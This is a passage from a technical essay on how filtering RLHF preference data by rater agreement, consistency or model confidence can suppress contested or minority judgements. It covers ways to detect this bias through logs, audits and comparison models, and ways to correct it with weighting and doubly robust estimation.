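A smaller comparison in the same paper is closer to what developers do when they discard ties. The team converted the five-point ratings to three points (disagree, neutral, agree), then made a binary version by dropping the neutral ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.225 with the neutral ratings and by 0.198 without them. The difference was only marginally significant, and the binary set was also smaller, but the result suggests that a mild filter sacrifices much less of the reduction in toxicity than requiring full consensus does.

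### Toxicity is not representation

Even a perfectly controlled version of this experiment would leave the question about minority views open. A model that gives bland answers to every prompt about gender would have a very low toxicity score, whatever it had learned about the people who disagreed. If two raters find a blunt answer toxic and a third thinks it is fair comment, a model that learns to avoid such answers becomes less toxic by following the majority's judgment over the third rater's.

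The toxicity scores also come from another model. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the scores 85% of the time. This reasonably supports using the scores to compare averages, but the check was too small to show whether the scoring model overlooks the same kinds of toxicity that a particular group overlooks.

Another experiment by the same team gives better evidence about whose values a model learns. The team trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant.

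These results support one step in the argument about filtering, that changing whose ratings are kept can change how a model behaves. They also suggest the change may be modest. Replacing all of the men's ratings with women's changed toxicity by about a sixth of the difference between requiring full consensus and keeping all ratings. A filter that only shifted the proportion of men and women would presumably change it less. Effects could be larger on questions where the groups differ more.

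Agreement within each group in this study was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, and 0.38 for both women and men. For the same responses, men had 18% lower odds than women of choosing a higher toxicity category (an odds ratio of 0.82). Ali and colleagues write that men rated the responses as 18% less toxic, which may make the gap seem larger than it was. An agreement filter on this data would therefore remove a lot of disagreement between people of the same gender, ethnicity or politics, and group averages would not show what those people had disagreed about.

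### Dropping inconsistent raters

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies inconsistency within a person's own ratings as a sign of unreliability. A consistency filter drops raters on this basis, instead of comparing them with other people as an agreement filter does. This seems safer, since someone with an unusual but firm opinion should pass.

Their main result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm. For each rater and theme, they computed

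inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme more alike than random prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters with lower ratios judged the prompts as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. Filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency goes with more permissive judgements, so it is not neutral noise around a shared opinion.

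Both headline figures probably overstate the effect of a filter. The 13.2-point gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. The 18.6% appears to combine two separate tests. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 prompts changed verdict when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 did when all five came from the less consistent half. Together that makes 28, or 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is how they calculated the figure, dropping the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts, which would still be a large effect for a step that developers might describe as quality control.

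#### What the ratio measures

A rater who judges carefully can have the same high ratio as an inconsistent one. One rater might give every prompt about drugs a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 10. The variance within each theme is zero, so this rater looks perfectly consistent. Another might judge case by case, giving scores from 10 to 90 within both themes depending on what each prompt asks for. The second rater's ratio is close to 1, even though both raters might give exactly the same scores if asked again a month later.

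A filter based on the ratio would therefore favour people who judge whole categories over people who judge individual requests. This could partly explain why the consistent raters were stricter, since someone who regards everything about drugs as harmful will also give mild cases high scores. If so, the filter changes the values in the data by selecting for a style of moral judgement that may have little to do with reliability.

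#### No identifiable group disappears

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from 14 traits, including gender, race, age, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures. None was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the estimated effects were small. The theme of the prompts explained more than four times as much of the variation as differences between raters did. The analysis included only 97 raters, so it could have missed modest effects, but they found no sign of a group that a filter would largely remove.

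This makes the shift in values harder to notice, and recording each rater's group would not help. A developer could find the same mix of ages, races and political views among the raters before and after filtering, and reasonably conclude that nothing important had changed, even though the average harm rating had risen.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

The same paper also contains a good argument for filtering. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they call these answers non-attitudes. Philip Converse found in 1964 that answers to some political questions changed almost at random when the same people answered again later. If preference data contains many non-attitudes, keeping every judgement would preserve noise rather than a diversity of values.

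Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated responses from language models. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same model's identical response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person had scored a friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers read each case and judged why the scores conflicted.

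| Content | Cases | No real opinion | Opinion formed on the spot | Misread or misunderstood | Real but unsettled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 44 cases, 25 (57%) were classed as non-attitudes. Dropping these ratings would lose nothing useful, so a defender of filtering could fairly cite them in its favor.

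But none of the 25 concerned values. In one of the value-laden cases, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, so the rater may have applied a different standard each time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such ratings still contain some information about what the rater cares about.

The split between greetings and values is so clean partly because of how the researchers classified cases. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not imagine a plausible preference about its content, which is almost always true of "Hello" and rarely true of a moral question. Four value-laden cases are also too few to show how often people lack opinions about values. The table supports removing contradictory ratings of small talk and plain facts, but it gives little guidance about the care-home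 case.

PluriHarms compared people's ratings of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words, and found more inconsistency on some topics than others. For questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. That share rose to 22% for questions about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The two wordings of the reactor request received average harm scores of 79.6 and 64.7. A filter that dropped these conflicting ratings would remove a larger share of the judgements about requests that a model might have to refuse than of those about harmless questions.

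Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings. They describe the effect on reward models as an open empirical question.

### Other experiments from 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained preference models on unanimous judgements only, on all judgements, and on one randomly chosen judgement per pair of replies, and found that data with lower agreement was still useful. However, annotators were choosing the more engaging reply, and the models were tested on how well they predicted those choices. A model could do well on this test without representing both sides of a moral dispute.

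*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train a reward model for a minority group. A general reward model scores each pair that members of the group have judged. Unlike most filters, the method drops the pair if the general model agrees with the group's label and keeps it if they disagree, on the theory that the disagreements show what is distinctive about the group. In the care-home case, if the general model favours honouring the parent's wish, the method would keep the group's votes for the move.

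The method also keeps many mistaken labels, because they disagree with the general model too. Suppose a group truly differs from the general model on 20% of pairs and 10% of its labels are wrong. Of every 100 labels, 18 correctly record a difference, and another 8 disagree only because the rater made a mistake. The method keeps all 26, so the share of errors rises from 10% to 31%. A developer who wants to preserve minority judgements this way would need to check the labels first.

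Muhumuza and colleagues studied the boundary between hateful and offensive posts. They suspect that reward models trained on aggregated labels become overconfident about exactly the questions on which people's values differ, and they suggest testing this hypothesis directly on reward models.

### What older work on classification adds

Researchers who study image and text classifiers have tested more thoroughly how data selection affects groups. Their datasets have a correct label for every example and usually record its class or group, so any loss to a group is easy to measure.

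*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several methods for pruning a training set. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, trains a preliminary model and keeps the images for which the model's probability for the correct class fluctuates most during training. When this method cut CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes completely. It also tended to cut the hardest classes most, although it arguably produced the best average accuracy of the methods tested.

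Dynamic Uncertainty keeps uncertain examples and drops stable ones, the reverse of what most preference filters do, so this result doesn't prove that uncertainty filters erase minorities. The hardest classes probably suffered because the preliminary model got many of their images wrong throughout training, so the probabilities barely changed and the method dropped those images as stable. The experiment also cut far more data than most documented preference filters do. Some other difficulty-based methods slightly reduced the gaps between classes.

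A rule applied to one example at a time can eliminate a whole category that nobody intended to remove, and average accuracy can hide the loss. In the same way, a developer who filters preference pairs by score could lose most pairs about a particular moral question, and there may be no list of categories to check.

Vysogorets and colleagues propose setting a quota for each class in proportion to its error rate, then choosing images at random within the class. Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average performance by less than 6%. The random choice matters as well as the quota. In a simplified model with two overlapping classes, the researchers show that a method can correctly remove more of the easy class and still leave the boundary between the classes almost unchanged, if it removes only typical examples and keeps all those near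 the boundary. Preserving the number of examples in a category is therefore not enough, because a preference dataset could keep its share of pairs about dementia care and still lose the pairs that pose dilemmas.

#### When a model is confidently wrong

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Across five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, declining the uncertain cases raised average accuracy but widened accuracy gaps between groups. On MultiNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, answering only half of the cases raised the classifier's accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell.

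Accuracy can fall when a classifier is confident for a bad reason, such as associating a hair colour with one gender. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 photographs in some group right and 40 wrong, and is confident in most of its wrong answers. If it declines to answer the 50 cases it is least certain about, it might lose 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. It would then be right on 20 of the remaining 50, so its accuracy would fall from 60% to 40%.

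Jones and colleagues also tested whether the widening gaps were inevitable. They compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. But when they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, abstaining on uncertain cases improved accuracy for every group. This training required knowing which group each example belonged to.

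These classifiers abstained after training, and nobody retrained them on the cases they did answer. How far the result applies to preference data depends on where the labels come from. If a judge model labels the pairs and the developer drops its close calls, the comparison is direct, because the judge's confident mistakes about a group stay in the data as training labels. If people label the pairs and a model only measures how close the responses are, the human labels can still correct the model's confident mistakes, as they can with an entropy filter. A filter that keeps only the labels that match a model's predictions removes that correction.

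## How can the bias be detected?

A developer who has only the filtered data can't tell whether the filter biased it. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens et al., 2008) proves that for any model in which data are missing not at random, there is a model in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they imply about the missing data.

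Suppose raters cast 1,000 votes on pairs like the care-home one. A filter keeps 600, and the developer deletes the other 400.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept votes | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| Deleted votes, if the filter treated both sides alike | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Deleted votes, if it dropped more of those for B | 220 | 180 | 55% |
| All votes, if the filter treated both sides alike | 800 | 200 | 80% |
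| All votes, if it dropped more of those for B | 700 | 300 | 70% |

An even-handed filter would have kept 60% of the votes on each side, while a biased one would have kept 69% of the votes for A and 40% of those for B. Both would leave 480 votes for A and 120 for B, so no test on those 600 votes can tell the two filters apart. Like the even-handed version, the twin in the proof divides the missing votes in the same proportions as the kept ones, separately for each kind of case that the records distinguish.

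Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether they favoured independence, whether they would vote, or both. Four models that assumed non-random missingness matched the observed answers perfectly, yet their estimates of the share who would turn out and vote yes ranged from 74.1% to 86.7%. All four had the same missing-at-random counterpart, which fit the observed answers equally well but gave an estimate of 89.2%. The actual result was 88.5%, so the counterpart was the most accurate, but this could be known only from the vote itself. Nor should a missing-at-random model be expected to be as accurate when a filter drops votes because they disagree with others.

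High agreement among the remaining raters doesn't help detect the bias either, as HelpSteer's kappa scores showed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent raters or labels. That claim is too strong, since people do agree about many things.

### Comparing kept and dropped pairs

The easiest way to check for the bias is to log everything the filter drops. For each dropped pair, the log should contain the text, every vote before merging with the ID of the rater who cast it, the rule that removed the pair, and any score the rule used. The developer can then compare the kept and dropped pairs by topic, by the values at stake, by rater group, and by which side each rater chose.

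A regression can separate these factors. One suitable form, with each vote as a data point, is

ln P(vote kept) = a + b₁ × topic + b₂ × value at stake + b₃ × rater group + b₄ × side taken.

The coefficient b₄ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' retention rates, which equals the error the filter adds to the reward gap. With three raters and a unanimity rule, a vote for A on the care-home pair is kept 49% of the time and a vote for B 9% of the time. So b₄ is ln(0.49/0.09), or 1.69, which accounts for the rise in the gap from 0.85 to 2.54. An ordinary logistic regression would give 2.27, because it compares odds instead of rates. The developer should let b₄ vary by topic, since a filter could favour one side in some disputes but not in others. The standard errors should also account for votes on the same pair being kept or dropped together.

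Developers have to define the opposing sides without using the panel's majority. A unanimity rule removes every outvoted judgement by definition, so finding that the filter drops minority votes would add no information. A better method is to label each response by what it argues for, such as honouring the parent's wish or moving the parent to safety, and compare how often the filter keeps votes for each position.

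Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) made this kind of comparison in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, using web text for pretraining, a model's initial training. They took five samples of about 100,000 documents, linked the people named in them to a database of gender and origin, and ran seven filters. One list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A filter that kept text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men.

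A breakdown by occupation showed that, among Western women, the harm filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Much of the loss may therefore have come from one kind of page, whereas the gender figures alone might have suggested that the filters disfavoured women in general. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of a filter for image and text data, recommends that developers report and evaluate their filters and justify what they count as quality.

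Existing votes can also show whether a filter's signal predicts agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) hid one rater's vote on each HelpSteer3 pair and tested whether strong preferences among the other raters predicted which response the hidden vote favored. The hidden vote agreed with the others only 3.65 percentage points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak, which only weakly supports filtering by preference strength. The true difference may be larger, because NVIDIA had already removed the pairs with the widest disagreement.

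### Asking more people about a sample

An audit sample is a random selection of the pairs that the filter would drop, sent to more raters. The developer needs one to learn how people would have voted on pairs that nobody judged, or how a larger panel would have split on pairs that had one rater, because a log doesn't contain this information.

If half of the pairs in a sample of n are contested, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). This is 9.8 percentage points for 100 pairs, 4.9 for 400, and 2.5 for 1,600. The size of the dropped set hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. But if 400 pairs are spread evenly over ten topics, each topic has only 40 pairs and a margin of about 15 points. If disputes over values make up 6% of the dropped pairs, a sample of 400 will contain about 24 of them. Developers who care most about those disputes should sample the relevant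 topics more heavily and record the sampling rates, which they will also need if they later use the audit to reweight the training data.

For the counts in the table, a small audit would be enough to show whether the filter is biased. Suppose new raters cast one vote on each of 100 randomly chosen dropped judgements. A would get about 80 votes if the filter was unbiased and about 55 if it was biased. The new raters must come from the same population as the original ones, or a difference between the two groups could be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

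#### How many raters?

Three raters are too few to identify contested pairs, since they will all agree on 37% of pairs that divide raters 70 to 30 overall. Ten raters will all agree on only 3% of such pairs. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found that raters divided almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on around a quarter of chatbot conversations, and warns that the usual three to five raters could easily miss such disagreement.

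Two papers reach different conclusions about how to divide a budget between pairs and raters, partly because they serve different purposes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) concludes that rating n documents once gives more stable rankings of competing systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that even with 1,000 items, separating two models by how well they matched people's responses took at least 25 raters per item. Random errors in single ratings average out when the aim is to rank systems, but one rating per pair can't show how people split on that pair.

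In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart, using 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They simulated one model that answered like the raters and another in which they altered 30% of the responses at random. Comparing the shares of raters who chose each label detected the difference with 1,000 ratings, at 100 per conversation, while comparing only the most popular labels took 5,000. But those 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations, far too few to represent what a filter drops. For an audit, ten raters on each of 400 pairs, or 4,000 judgements, would be a reasonable compromise.

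Pandita and colleagues also show why those judgements should come from many different people. Each rater's habits affect everything they judge, so 20 votes from one person provide less information than 20 votes from 20 people. In a dataset of online comments that people rated in batches of 20, accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed for the most-popular-label comparison from 500 to 2,500.

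Some raters should see the same pair twice so that the developer can distinguish unstable judgements from lasting disagreements. In the 2023 study of chatbot conversations, 19 people rated some conversations in two separate phases, answering 25 questions about each. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times.

#### Two audits of dropped data

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, give an unusually clear account of what a filter rejected. They generated pairs of customer-service conversations, instructing the agent in one to perform better than the agent in the other. Two language models then checked the pairs in turn, and each rejected any pair in which it preferred the wrong conversation. Three people judged each of 150 pairs drawn before filtering. The majority agreed with the intended label on 84.6% of the pairs that passed both models, 14 of the 36 that the first model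 rejected, and 8 of the 10 that the second rejected.

The first model therefore removed mostly bad labels, although more than a third of the labels it rejected were good. The second may have removed mostly good labels, but with only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the share of good labels runs from about 49% to 94%. Chang and colleagues drew their sample from all the pairs, so it included only 46 rejected ones. Sampling more of the rejected pairs would have given a more precise estimate at the same cost. The human majority is also an imperfect standard, since the three raters were split on 49% of the pairs.

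An audit can lead developers to abandon a filter. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of training data for an agent that acts in a physical or simulated environment, includes three audits with blinded judges. Two of the filter's rules turned out to measure whether an example was coherent and were poor at detecting whether it was correct. The researchers then changed all of the filter's rules to flag examples instead of dropping them. Developers can easily blind an audit of preference data too, by mixing kept and dropped pairs and not telling the raters which are which.

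### Training three models

The check that takes the most compute tests whether removing the data changed the model. The developer trains one model on the filtered set, one on a random subset of the same size and one on all the data, then compares their behaviour on contested prompts.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Random subset against all data | The effect of having less data |
| Filtered set against random subset | The effect of which pairs the filter chose |
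| Filtered set against all data | The net effect of using the filter |

Ali and colleagues' experiment on toxicity did not include a random subset. Lin and colleagues included random subsets but measured overall win rates, which contested prompts barely affect.

Several details can distort the comparison. If the filter removes most moral questions, the filtered set will differ from the random one in its mix of topics as well as in which pairs remain within each topic. A fourth model, trained on a random subset with the same mix of topics as the filtered set, would separate these effects. The model trained on all the data should learn from individual votes rather than majority labels, which omit the dissent. Each model also needs several training runs with different random seeds, and the random subset needs several draws, because ordinary variation between runs could otherwise look like an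 effect of the filter.

The developer can then test whether the filter only sharpened preferences, as a unanimity rule with a fixed number of raters should, or changed the relative weight of different values. If dividing all the filtered model's rewards by a single number makes its predictions match those of the random-subset model, the filter only sharpened preferences. Otherwise, it changed the relative weights.

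### What to measure

On contested prompts, the outcomes to measure are how well the model predicts the actual split in opinion, how closely it agrees with each group, and how many different positions it expresses.

The basic measure for a reward model is the average absolute difference between the preference shares it predicts and the actual shares among raters. A model that predicts 93% on the care-home pair, where the actual share is 70%, is off by 23 percentage points. Developers should also record the direction of each error, because consistently overstating the majority is a different problem from erring in both directions. The actual shares are estimated from a limited number of raters, so even a perfect model would appear to make errors. With a true split of 70 to 30, it would appear to be off by about 11 points on average with ten raters and about 6 with 40. This affects every model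 being compared, so the differences between their scores are more reliable than the scores themselves.

Measuring a model's agreement with each group separately can reveal losses that the overall figure understates. In the earlier example with two groups of raters, 80% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one prefer A. A model that predicts 70% is 10 points away from the larger group and 40 from the smaller one. After filtering, a model that predicts 93% is 13 and 63 points away, so the error grows by 3 points for the larger group and 23 for the smaller one.

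The range of positions in the policy's responses matters because users see those responses and not the rewards. To measure it, the developer can sample 50 responses to each prompt, record the position each one takes, and count how many reasonable positions appear. In the two-group calculation with β at 0.5, the minority's answer made up about one response in nine without a filter and one in 530 with a unanimity filter. Fifty samples would almost certainly include that answer without the filter but would miss it 91% of the time with the filter. Responses that explain both sides need their own category, because otherwise a policy that always explains both sides would look narrow.

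Somebody also has to decide which positions are reasonable. Chua and colleagues left this to their participants, who could accept several responses or reject them all, because a forced choice between two responses can't show that both are acceptable. Participants also gave a short written reason for each judgement.

### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely seven open reward models, tested in 2024, match the opinions of different groups. The questions came from PRISM and from OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from American opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups.

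The method has four steps:

1. Give the reward model a survey question followed by one of the possible answers, and record the reward. Repeat for every answer.
2. Convert the rewards into shares by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. Measure the distance between these shares and those of a group of people. For answers on an ordered scale, the distance also reflects how far apart the answers are.
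4. Divide by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1, and average over all questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

On PRISM, the models scored between 0.732 and 0.930 at matching respondents as a whole. Scores depended more on the model than on the group. But on OpinionQA, the order of the groups' scores tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably bring a model closer to that group's opinions.

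The scores depend on the scale of the rewards. A model that gives every answer almost the same reward produces nearly equal shares, which can never score below 0.5 on an ordered question with four answers. A model that gives the answers very different rewards can score 0. Some of the variation between models may therefore reflect how far apart their rewards are rather than whose answers they favor.

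Standard RLHF depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as the ranking of answers, although Elle argues that reward models with the same rankings lead to the same language model.

The study didn't test filtering. Its seven models differ in training data, design and size, so their scores can't show what caused any mismatch. Researchers could apply the same method to models trained on the filtered set, the random subset and all the data to see whether a filter moves a reward model away from particular groups. Those models would share a design and a training loss, so the scale of their rewards would be a useful part of the result.

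### A test set that escapes the filter

All of these measurements fail if the test pairs have passed the same filter as the training pairs. If labels for the care-home pair are kept only when three raters agree, 93% of them favour A. On a test that uses those labels, the filtered model's prediction of 93% would look perfect, and a model that had correctly learned the 70 to 30 split would look 23 points wrong.

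Benchmark designers often filter this way because they want clear answers. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models know when to apply a user's stored preferences, kept only items on which all three annotators agreed. This removed 5.7% of the candidates, mostly borderline cases that people could interpret differently. Chang and colleagues' dataset also contains only pairs that passed both of their model judges. This is sensible for testing whether a model gets clear cases right, but it makes the benchmarks unsuitable for detecting a loss of contested views.

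The developer should therefore set aside test prompts before any filtering and have a large panel judge them. Further prompts could come from Community Alignment, the dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and were told to rely only on their own opinions.

Choosing the disputed pairs can introduce another bias. If a developer selects pairs on which ten raters split 5 to 5, some of those even splits will be due to chance, and a new panel would divide less evenly on them. A model that correctly predicted the new panel's votes would then seem to exaggerate the majority. The developer can avoid this by using half of the raters to select the pairs and the other half to measure the split.

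### When group averages hide the change

Ghafouri and colleagues' results suggest that a filter can change the values in a dataset without changing the demographic mix of its raters. Suppose that men and women both split 70 to 30 in favour of A on the care-home pair, and that panels are mixed at random. After a unanimity filter, men and women supply the same proportions of the votes as before, but both groups appear to favour A by 93 to 7. Neither checking the raters' demographics nor comparing men's votes with women's would reveal this shift.

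Averaging over questions can hide a change too. If a filter lowered a model's match with a group by 0.23 on ten of OpinionQA's 493 questions, the group's average score would fall by less than 0.005. Developers should compare the split within each group and the differences between groups before and after filtering, separately for each disputed question.

Developers can also group raters by their votes instead of their demographics. If people who favour personal choice over safety tend to do so on many prompts, their votes will form a cluster even if they share no demographic trait. Developers can then check how many of that cluster's votes survive the filter. This method requires that many raters judge the same pairs and that the data include identifiers linking each rater's votes. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluation datasets usually lack such identifiers.

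## Can statistical correction recover the missing judgements?

A developer who finds that a filter is biased may be able to correct for it without collecting every missing judgement. Statisticians correct for missing data by giving extra weight to the kept cases that resemble the dropped ones, modelling the process that removed the data, or calculating the range of answers that the missing data could produce. Designers of recommender systems have used such methods for years, because people mostly rate films and products they expect to like.

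Researchers have done much less of this with preference data. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, a May 2026 review by Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, lists missing-data modelling, sensitivity analysis and partial identification (finding a range instead of a single answer) as research directions for such data. Some robustness tests assume that judgements are missing at random. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) borrowed a set of simulated rater errors in which raters skip a comparison if both options look poor, but its own data had only one option per judgement, so it treated skips as random.

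### Weighting the pairs that remain

Inverse probability weighting divides each kept pair's training loss by the chance that the filter would keep it:

weighted loss = (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ ℓᵢ / πᵢ

N is the number of pairs before filtering, ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i, Rᵢ is 1 if the filter keeps the pair and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability of keeping it. Each kept pair is weighted by 1/πᵢ, so one that had a one-in-five chance of being kept counts five times. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the full data.

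Inverse-probability weighting fails for a hard threshold, which violates positivity because πᵢ is zero for every pair below it. Keeping a random sample of those pairs fixes this. Suppose a filter rates 7,000 of 10,000 pairs as confident and 3,000 as uncertain. The developer keeps all the confident pairs at weight 1 and a random fifth of the uncertain ones, 600 pairs, at weight 5. The weights add up to 10,000, with 30% of the total on uncertain pairs, as in the unfiltered data.

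Unequal weights make estimates less precise. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted pairs as (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 10,000² / (7,000 + 600 × 25), or about 4,500.

| Uncertain pairs kept | Weight on each | Total pairs kept | Equivalent number of equally weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 8,500 | 7,700 |
| 600 | 5 | 7,600 | 4,500 |
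| 300 | 10 | 7,300 | 2,700 |

A plain random sample of 7,600 pairs would be just as unbiased and more precise overall, so the weighted scheme makes sense only if uncertain pairs cost more to label than confident ones, for example because each needs ten raters or an expert. Weighting mainly reduces the precision of averages over the whole dataset. If a moral question comes up only in uncertain pairs, all the pairs about it have the same weight and are as informative as any other random sample of that size.

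#### Weights that ignore the vote

Weights based only on the text can restore the mix of topics but not the proportion of votes on each side. If three raters must agree, 37% of pairs like the care-home one survive. A model that predicts survival from the text would give every surviving pair a weight of 1/0.37, so 93% of the weighted votes would still favour A. To recover the 70 to 30 split, the developer would have to weight votes for A by 1/0.49 and votes for B by 1/0.09, which they could calculate only if they already knew the split.

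Random retention avoids this. If the developer keeps a random fifth of the split panels, with all their votes, and gives each panel a weight of 5, the weighted votes divide 70 to 30 on average. The developer sets the survival probability, so doesn't have to estimate it.

Recommender systems rarely have this advantage, since users decide what to rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied inverse probability weighting to ratings, which usually means estimating the probabilities. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) calls the method's sensitivity to those estimates and its high variance important unsolved problems. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N can reduce the variance, a technique that *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022) traces to the 2016 paper. Capping large weights can also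 reduce it, but this brings back some of the bias, because the capped cases are the ones the filter removes most often. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct the estimated probabilities. An audit sample could do the same for a preference filter.

### Adding a model's predictions

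Keeping a fifth of the uncertain pairs leaves 2,400 of them without human labels. A judge model can label those cheaply, but it may be biased. Doubly robust estimation uses the judge's answers everywhere and then corrects them with the human ones:

estimated loss = (1/N) × Σ [ℓ̂ᵢ + Rᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ) / πᵢ]

Here ℓ̂ᵢ is the loss the model predicts for a pair, and ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ is the error in that prediction, which the developer can calculate only if a person has judged the pair.

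Suppose that all 3,000 uncertain pairs resemble the care-home one. The judge favours A in 80% of them, and also in 80% of the 600 that people have labelled. People favour A in 70% of those 600, so the judge is 10 points too high, and subtracting this from its overall figure gives 70%. Combining the 600 human labels with the judge's uncorrected labels for the other 2,400 would give 78%.

The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of its two parts to be right. If the survival probabilities are right, the human labels correct for the judge's bias. If the judge's predictions are right on average, its errors cancel out even when the probabilities are wrong. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased. Under a hard threshold, the developer never sees the judge's errors on the dropped pairs, so the estimate for those pairs rests entirely on the judge's predictions. Liu and colleagues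 allow any pattern of selection when they estimate a range, but to give an exact answer they also need labels to be missing at random and every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled.

Doubly robust estimation cuts the data needed by less on contested questions than on factual ones. Suppose half of the uncertain pairs split 90 to 10 and the other half 50 to 50. Even a judge that predicted every split exactly would reduce the variance of the estimated average by only about 15%, because most of the variation comes from people disagreeing about the same pair. On factual questions, a good judge could remove most of the variance.

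#### Two versions for preference training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. Their loss has two parts:

[average of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs] − [average of w × (ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)) over the human-labelled pairs]

The AI evaluator also labels the human-labelled pairs, so that the second part can measure the evaluator's bias. The weight w accounts for the two sets containing responses from different models. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, the method came close to training on all the available clean labels, although models provided the labels where human ones were unavailable.

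The theory assumes that the prompts in both sets come from the same distribution, and a filter can easily break this assumption. If the human-labelled set contains only pairs on which raters agreed, it measures the AI evaluator's errors only on easy questions. An evaluator that makes no errors on those questions would receive no correction, and its bias on the care-home question would pass into the policy unchanged.

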